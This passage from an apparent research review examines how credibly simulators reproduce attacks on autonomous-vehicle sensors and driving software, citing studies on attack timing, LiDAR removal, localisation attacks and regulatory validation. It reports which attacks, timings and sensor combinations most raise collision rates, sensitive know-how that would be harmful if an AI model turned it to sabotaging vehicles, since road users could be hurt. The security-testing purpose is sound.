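| Vehicle ahead seems to leave the lane | 2.8 percent | 17.3 percent |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to vanish | 10.4 percent | 82.6 percent |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to be out of the way | 3.5 percent | 84.1 percent |
| All four together | 5.1 percent | 52.6 percent |

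Across 851 runs, including two further situations in which a road user falsely seemed to enter the lane, the share with emergency braking rose from 27.0 to 75.2 percent. The researchers also made 131 runs in mixed traffic, choosing the target, type of attack and time at random. These led to three emergency stops and no collisions. A tester who had only those 131 runs might have judged the car safe.

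Some of the collisions Jha and colleagues counted may have been near misses. The simulator halted when the car came within four metres of something, so they counted a collision whenever the car's safety margin fell below four metres. This margin is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus its stopping distance. The comparison between the two versions is still fair because both used the same criterion, but it does not separate the effects of start time and duration.

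RoboTack also shows that a single test can both underestimate and overestimate the danger. Its intelligent timing removes one reason for underestimating it. But the attacker could read the source code and alter the live camera images, which is far more than someone at the roadside could do.

More recent work suggests that timing still matters with driving software trained by newer methods. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, tested an attack in CARLA that replaces current sensor data with data from ten steps earlier, at most 30 times in an episode of up to 50 steps. The attack program learned when to attack and whether to delay the camera image or the speed and route data. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

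| Driving software | No attack | Random times, one input | Random times, both inputs | Learned times and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 18.6 |
| Driver based on a vision-language model | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

The first three drivers learned by trial and error. For the fourth, the attack could delay only the images. With random timing and one delayed input, PPO crashed slightly less often than without an attack, so a tester could easily have concluded that old data did no harm. The learned attack caused nearly nine times as many collisions with about 24 strikes per episode instead of 30.

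These drivers are weak, though, and PPO crashed in nearly 7 percent of short episodes without any attack. The attack program had also trained for 800,000 steps against the same driver it was tested on. Two of the published rates, 18.2 and 18.6 percent, don't correspond to a whole number of the 250 episodes that Xiong and Chang describe. The gap between random and learned attacks is too large for these problems to explain, but the study doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of choosing the input.

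### Attacks that react, combine sensors or evade a defence

An attacker can also respond to what the car does. In the T-shirt study, the car stopped in 18 of 60 runs when pairs of pedestrians with a picture walked at the car's speed, and in none of 60 when they stood still. A script with only standing pedestrians would have missed this effect, although real pedestrians could hardly match the car's speed exactly.

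Recorded data can't show how the attacker and the car react to each other, so *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) repeats its attack in a closed-loop CARLA test. In the scenario, cars share what their sensors detect, and one of them sends slightly false information that it recalculates as it drives. The other car braked without reason on 9 of the 12 roads where it had driven normally before.

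Scripts that attack only one sensor can't show what happens when the others are wrong too. In Xiong and Chang's tests, delaying both inputs at random times caused three times as many PPO collisions as delaying one. For SAC and DARRL, the difference could be due to chance. When both inputs were equally old, the camera image and the speed data still matched, so a check that only compares them would not detect the delay.

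Defences face a similar problem. The detector built in the study of false shared data recognised the attack in all 22 runs, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 13 percent even if the attack doesn't change. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for false data that it accepts, and the redesigned stop signs show how much such an adjustment can matter.

A system that resists one attack may not resist another. Xiong and Chang also tried small, computed changes to the sensor data. These caused collisions in 32.2 percent of DARRL's episodes, compared with 18.6 percent for delayed data. PPO did worse with delayed data, which caused collisions in 35.6 percent of its episodes, compared with 16.8 percent for the computed changes.

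### The direction of each bias

The errors don't cancel out. A script that combines perfect manipulation with poor timing could overstate the danger from a roadside attacker and understate the danger from malware in the same car. Several assumptions can bias a result in either direction. One is the start time. A script may time the attack poorly, but a tester who searches for the worst moment gives the attacker better timing than anyone at the roadside is likely to have. Another is the realism of the simulated sensors, which the table leaves out.

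| Assumption in the test | Effect on the estimated danger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The intended error appears in every frame | Overstates it | 28 of 30 combinations had no effect on the commercial cars tested by Wang and colleagues |
| The attacker knows the neural network completely | Overstates it for outsiders | One hiding attack had an estimated success rate of 45.1 percent with this knowledge and 12.4 percent without it |
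| Each frame succeeds or fails independently | Either way | At 50 percent success, the chance of five in a row within 20 scans is 25 percent if frames are independent, 73 percent if results tend to repeat and zero if they alternate |
| The average detector error predicts the driving | Either way | One pattern hid a stop sign in 71.2 percent of frames without causing a violation, while another caused one in every run with 62.3 percent |
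| No driver intervenes | Overstates it for cars with a driver | A simulated driver prevented 83.3 percent of hazards from false acceleration but none from false steering |
| One braking setting represents all cars | Either way | The same stop-sign pattern caused no violations with hard braking, but 20 or 50 percent with gentle braking |
| The attack starts at a fixed or random time | Understates it, unless the tester chose the worst moment | Chosen timing and duration raised collisions from 5.1 to 52.6 percent in the tests by Jha and colleagues |
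| The attack doesn't react to the car | Understates it | Walking pairs of pedestrians stopped the car in 18 of 60 runs, standing pairs in none |
| The attack affects only one input | Understates it for some drivers | Delaying both inputs tripled PPO's collisions in the tests by Xiong and Chang, with no clear effect on two other drivers |
| The attacker doesn't adapt to the car or its defences | Understates it | Redesigned stop-sign patterns raised violations from zero to 72 percent on average in the simulations by Wang and colleagues |

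## How far simulated sensors match real ones, and how to check

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a system does in a simulator and what it does on the road. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, closing this gap was one of the seven main demands of people who test self-driving cars. In an attack test, a simulated sensor has to respond realistically to both the street and the attack. Researchers have measured how realistically simulated sensors respond to the street far more often than how realistically they respond to attacks.

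### Physical effects that the simulator leaves out

A simplification favours the attacker if it makes the attack look stronger than it would be on the road, and the defender if it makes the attack look weaker or prevents it. Few researchers have measured these biases, so most entries in the last column of the table are inferences from how each effect works.

| Effect | In CARLA's standard sensors | Whom the simplification favours |
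|---|---|---|
| Exposure | automatic exposure, but no overloaded pixels and no merging of several exposures | the attacker for printed patterns, which a badly exposed picture can wash out; the defender for pulsed light |
| Lens flare | drawn to look realistic | unknown, since the flare may be too weak or too strong |
| Rolling shutter | missing | the defender, because flickering light leaves no stripes |
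| Reflectivity | LiDAR intensity depends only on distance | the defender for materials that absorb laser light; the attacker for false objects, whose brightness doesn't have to match a material |
| Multiple reflections | each laser ray stops at the first surface | the defender, because mirrors have no effect |
| Beam width | each laser ray is a line with no width | unknown |
| Signal processing inside the sensor | missing | the attacker for false LiDAR points, which many newer sensors scatter or reject |

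Some entries are unknown because the same omission can favour either the attacker or the defender, as with beam width. A real beam can return two echoes from the edge of a car, which blurs the car's outline. CARLA leaves out the second echo, so a detector may find real cars more easily in CARLA than on the road, which favours the defender. But a sensor that reports two echoes might also keep the real one when an attacker adds a false one, in which case leaving out the second echo favours the attacker.

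Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Synth It Like KITTI*, describe another simplification in CARLA 0.9.15. Its LiDAR treats glass as solid, although real laser light at least partly passes through car windows. Changing the sensor alone could not fix this, because CARLA's LiDAR detects each moving vehicle as a coarse shape made of a single material, so they had to create new shapes for all vehicles that distinguish glass from metal. With the original shapes, an attacker who wants to hide a car also has to remove false returns from its windows, so the attack may look harder than it is.

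### Detectors trained on simulated scans

One way to measure the gap between simulated and real scans is to train a detector on simulated scans and test it on real ones. Marcus and colleagues report that earlier detectors trained only on synthetic data did far worse on real scans than detectors trained on real data. Their own detector, trained on scans from nine CARLA towns, worked well on real scans from KITTI. After further training on a small share of the real scans, it almost matched a detector trained on real data, and after further training on all of them, it did slightly better.

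Part of the improvement had nothing to do with laser physics. A detector learns how large a box to draw around a car, and the boxes in CARLA and KITTI differ. Marcus and colleagues therefore shortened each simulated box by

0.2 metres + 0.25 × (length of the box − length covered by its points)

A 4.5-metre box whose points cover 3.7 metres shrinks to 4.1 metres, halfway between the two. The researchers who shrink boxes this way call such adjustments crucial for precise detection on real data. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) cites earlier evidence that differences in object size account for most of the gap between driving datasets. A detector's poor score on real scans is therefore weak evidence that the simulated laser is unrealistic, because the virtual cars may be the wrong size.

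Unknown sensor settings can also distort the comparison. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) compares real street scans with scans from CARLA, but the company that made the real scans didn't disclose its exact sensor configuration, so the researchers had to estimate it. The CARLA sensor they used labels every point with the type of object it hit but doesn't simulate noise, so they added random distance errors to its scans afterwards.

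*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* corrects simulated roadside scans using a few statistics from real ones. Matching the density of points in each small region of space made the simulated scans about as similar to real scans as two sets of real scans are to each other. For an attack test, this is evidence of realism only for the parts of the scan that the attacker leaves alone. Ordinary recordings contain no light from an attacker, so matching them doesn't show how the sensor would respond to that light.

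### The same driving test in different simulators

If the same test passes in one simulator and fails in another, at least one of the results differs from what would happen on a real road. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed and a simple simulator. They tested Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, in CARLA and in a simpler simulator that gives the software the true positions of all obstacles and simplifies the car's motion. They tested the path planner FrenetiX in the detailed simulator BeamNG and in CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional.

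The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5 percent of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, mostly in runs where neither reported a failure. Both reported a failure in 1.7 percent of all scenarios, or about ten. When at least one simulator reported a failure, the other did too in only 4 to 7 percent of cases.

The simple simulator mostly erred by missing failures. When a slower car cut in front of the tested car, a search using only the simple simulator found no failures that CARLA confirmed in 3,675 tests. A search in CARLA found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, so that a search could use the simple simulator, which is faster, in those cases. This found more failures in the same time, but 16 to 20 percent of the sampled tests that had passed in the simple simulator failed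 in CARLA.

The study treats the detailed simulator as correct without comparing it with a road test. The two simulators differ in both sensing and vehicle physics, so the results don't show which caused the disagreements. The CARLA runs used 0.15-second steps, longer than the 0.1-second limit for CARLA's physics at default settings, so some failures may come from the simulator.

Detailed simulators can also give different results for the same test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, camera-based lane-keeping software drove along the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Across the study, 47 percent of the failures found with one simulator also occurred in the others. When the search for failures used several simulators from the start, the share rose to 70 percent.

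*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compares two commercial simulators and identifies two reasons their test results differ. In 45 scenarios, the pedestrian detector failed in the first simulator but worked in the second. In another 106, the car and the pedestrian moved differently in the second simulator and did not come close enough for the situation to be critical, so a difference in movement alone can change a test result.

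None of these studies included an attack. A tester who repeats an attack in a second simulator also has to check that the attack is the same in both. Even then, agreement between the simulators is not evidence that a real attacker could carry out the attack.

### R-CARLA replaces the car's physics

*R-CARLA* (Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) adapts CARLA for autonomous racing, where tyre grip matters more than in town traffic. It switches off CARLA's physics and keeps its sensors. In each step, a separate program receives the steering and acceleration commands, calculates the car's new position with a model of its tyre forces, and sends that position to CARLA, which places the car there and produces the sensor data. CARLA's simulated motion sensor relies on the disabled physics, so R-CARLA includes a replacement.

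They also built virtual copies of real race tracks from LiDAR recordings. Their program removes stray points, thins out the rest and connects them into surfaces. For one track, this reduced 1.75 million points to about 26,000. The copy records the track's shape but not how strongly each surface reflects laser light.

To measure the gap, Brunner and colleagues drove a half-size gokart around a real track with the same software they used in the simulator. The simulated lap time was off by 5.48 seconds with CARLA's own physics and by 1.03 seconds with the new physics. The error in the largest sideways deviation from the planned path also fell, from 1.12 to 0.73 metres. Better physics could give security testers more realistic braking distances, although the study didn't test emergency braking.

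The paper also claims an 81 percent reduction in the sensor gap, but this figure comes from lap times too. For a small model car, the simulated lap time was closer to the real one when the software estimated the car's position from simulated sensor data than when it received the exact position. That doesn't measure how realistic the simulated LiDAR is, because an error in the sensor could cancel an error elsewhere. The 81 percent figure also excludes the gokart, for which using simulated sensors increased the lap-time error from 0.46 to 1.03 seconds.

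In a separate test, the software used simulated scans to find its position on two maps, one built from simulated data and one from real data. The typical position error was 14.7 centimetres on the simulated map and 16.4 centimetres on the real one. The similar errors show that the virtual track has nearly the right shape, which is expected because the researchers built it from a recording of the real track. The test didn't compare simulated scans with real ones directly, and the study included no attacks.

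### One localisation attack in recordings, software and on the road

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, tested the same kind of attack in three settings. The attack targets software that works out the car's position by fitting one LiDAR scan to another scan or to a map. The software looks for landmarks that appear in both and calculates the rotation R and shift t that minimise

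sum of w × |R p + t − q|²

where p and q are the positions of the same landmark in the two scans, and w is the weight the software gives to that pair. The attacker has a copy of the matching software, finds the landmarks with the highest weights and covers the objects there with a material that absorbs laser light. CARLA's standard LiDAR, which ignores materials, could not reproduce this attack.

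The researchers first ran model-level tests, which score a single network's output without any driving. They deleted the landmarks from KITTI recordings. The table shows how often three networks matched two scans to within 0.3 metres and half a degree.

| Network | Without an attack | Lowest share under attack |
|---|---|---|
| HRegNet | 66.3 percent | 52.6 percent |
| D3Feat | 72.9 percent | 56.9 percent |
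| GeoTransformer | 94.4 percent | 78.9 percent |

The second test used Autoware's complete localisation system, which compares scans with a map by a different method and also uses GPS and motion sensors. The researchers deleted six regions from the scans at a crossroads. The position error reached 0.28 metres and later 0.5 metres, then shrank after the car left the area. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres on each side, so an error of 0.5 metres would use up much of the margin but would not by itself take the car out of its lane.

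Finally, they covered real objects beside a road and drove past with a 16-laser LiDAR, assuming GPS was unavailable. For one pair of scans, HRegNet's position error rose from 1.1 to 2.3 metres. GeoTransformer had resisted the attack best on the recordings, but covering a single region raised its error from 0.13 to 5.95 metres.

Lao and colleagues describe the effect as "highly consistent" across all three settings and conclude that manufacturers must not rely on simulation alone. The attack increased the error in every setting, but the size of the effect and the ranking of the networks changed. These differences support the warning better than the consistency does, because identical results would be a reason to trust simulation.

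The study can't show how much of the change came from moving to the real world, because the road test also used a sensor with a quarter as many lasers, on which the networks had not been trained. The researchers also chose pairs of scans that looked especially vulnerable, while the results on recordings are averages. For a fair comparison, they could have used software to delete the covered regions from their own road scans, then compared the results with those from the scans taken after covering the objects. A second drive without any covering would have shown how much the error varies from one drive to the next.

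All three tests also ended with the estimated position and didn't use it to steer a car, so they don't show whether the false position would have made the car leave its lane. Wang and colleagues' tests of altered stop signs show how much testing the car's response can matter.

### From one measurement to a credible simulation

A tester can make a simulated attack more credible by comparing some of its results with measurements. This takes five steps:

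1. Measure the attack on a real sensor at several distances, angles and speeds. Record the failures as well as the successes, and repeat the measurements without the attack.
2. Fit an error model to the measurements and state how uncertain each value is.
3. Reproduce the measured situation in the simulator and compare the results.
4. Extrapolate to situations that nobody has measured, such as a higher speed or denser traffic.
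5. Confirm a few of the most important predictions with real hardware.

The final result has to include the uncertainty from the second step. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR in 14 of 20 test drives. The success rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 85 percent. If the simulated car crashes in 80 percent of runs in which the pedestrian is hidden and in none of the others, the probability of a crash under attack is between 38 and 68 percent. This range is still too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from the limited number of simulated runs and any errors in the simulator.

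A model also needs testing on measurements that the researchers did not use to fit it. The mirror study did not include such a test. A harder test would have been to leave out each of its nine combinations of mirror area and angle in turn and predict it from the other eight.

When reproducing the measured situation, the tester should compare each stage separately, starting with the number and position of the LiDAR points, then the frames in which the detector finds the object, and finally the braking. Checking only where the car stops can miss errors that cancel out, such as a simulated detector that finds an obstacle too early and simulated brakes that are too weak. A sensible target is that the simulation should differ from a real drive by no more than two real drives differ from each other.

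Extrapolation is the least certain step. A model fitted at 8 kilometres per hour contains no information about how well an attacker can aim at a car travelling at 60. Attacks can also improve, as LiDAR removal attacks did between 2023 and 2025, so testers have to repeat the measurements when attackers develop new methods.

For the last step, hardware in the loop is usually the cheapest option. The tester connects the car's real computer to the simulator, which then has to run in real time. The test therefore includes computing delays, which CARLA's synchronous mode hides. The sensor data still come from the simulator, so any error in the LiDAR model remains. A small vehicle adds real sensors, and a full-size car on a closed track adds realistic speed and weight.

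### When nobody has measured the attack

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) published a toolkit of 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data, with 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. The faults range from a cracked lens and a dirty window to delayed frames and interference from other sensors. Most have four levels of severity. The toolkit can keep a fault active for a series of frames, and it records the random seeds so that others can recreate every altered frame.

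It also distinguishes between lasting and momentary faults. A crack stays in the same place in every frame, while random interference changes from frame to frame. Attack scripts need to make the same distinction, because trackers respond differently to the two kinds of fault.

Some routines follow physical formulas. In fog, the toolkit reduces the intensity of a LiDAR point at distance r to

intensity = original intensity × e^(−2σr), with σ = 3.912 / visibility

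If visibility is 100 metres, a point 50 metres away keeps 2 percent of its intensity. The researchers chose the severity levels for many other faults by judgement. They have not compared any levels with measurements from degraded sensors, and they describe results from the toolkit as evidence of sensitivity rather than as safety figures.

Such a toolkit can still help a tester decide what to measure. It works on recordings, but a tester could connect its routines to CARLA's data stream and increase the severity until the car begins to fail. If the car fails when 30 percent of the LiDAR points in front of it are missing, the tester can find out whether that failure matters by measuring whether a real attack can remove that many. This doesn't require a complete model of the attack.

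### Attacks on a small vehicle

In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) attacked a QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle with cameras, a LiDAR and a depth camera. In the first experiment, they blinded the depth camera with a laser while the car was driving. The attack device recorded when the laser was on, at the same sampling rate as the car. Keeping such a record is good practice for any validation because it shows which sensor readings the attack could have affected.

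The researchers then trained seven programs to recognise the attack from the vehicle's data. The best found 89.4 percent of the attacked samples but, judging from its published precision, also raised false alarms on about 22 percent of the normal ones. In a separate analysis, the researchers report no missed attacks and 4 percent false alarms, but this result comes from one of five test sets. That set contained 13,902 attacked samples and 3,893 normal ones, although by their description every set should have been about half and half, so the averages over all five sets are a safer guide. The published results don't cover how the blinded car braked.

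In the second experiment, Tsai and colleagues changed files of the object detector while the car was driving. The car regularly computed a digital fingerprint of these files and compared it with a trusted one. It detected every change, switched to a backup detector and still halted at a stop sign. In one run, detection took 0.03 seconds and restoring the files another 0.002. The researchers also tested checks that ran only every one, three or five seconds. At five-second intervals, a change could stay active for nearly five seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 67 metres.

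The QCar drove at 0.33 metres per second in this test, which the researchers compare to about 12 kilometres per hour for a full-size car. The comparison multiplies speed by ten, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 6 m/s², the QCar stops in 0.9 centimetres, equivalent to 9 centimetres at full size, while a real car at 12 kilometres per hour needs about 90 centimetres. A small vehicle can therefore confirm that an attack reaches the software through a real sensor and that a backup takes over, but it makes stopping in time look far easier than it would be for a full-size car. The study also didn't reproduce its runs in a simulator, so it doesn't measure how well a simulation would have predicted them.

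### What UN and EU rules require of virtual tests

Carmakers who want to use simulation to get an automated vehicle approved must show that the simulation is credible. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires them to show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario in question and that its results correlate with physical tests.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are more detailed. They assess a simulation by five properties, which also appear in UN guidelines on testing automated driving:

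- capability: what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive

The carmaker has to validate the parts of the simulation as well as the whole, and the EU text lists models of cameras, LiDAR and radar among those parts. The carmaker also has to analyse the uncertainty of the results. These requirements resemble the first three steps above, except that they concern how the sensors respond to ordinary traffic and weather.

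Neither set of rules explains how to validate a model of an attack. For cybersecurity, Regulation 157 refers to UN Regulation 155, which the EU also applies, but Regulation 155 doesn't specify how to test a camera or a LiDAR. A carmaker could therefore show that its simulated LiDAR measures real cars accurately and meet the credibility requirements for that purpose, yet have no evidence that the same model responds correctly to a false pulse.
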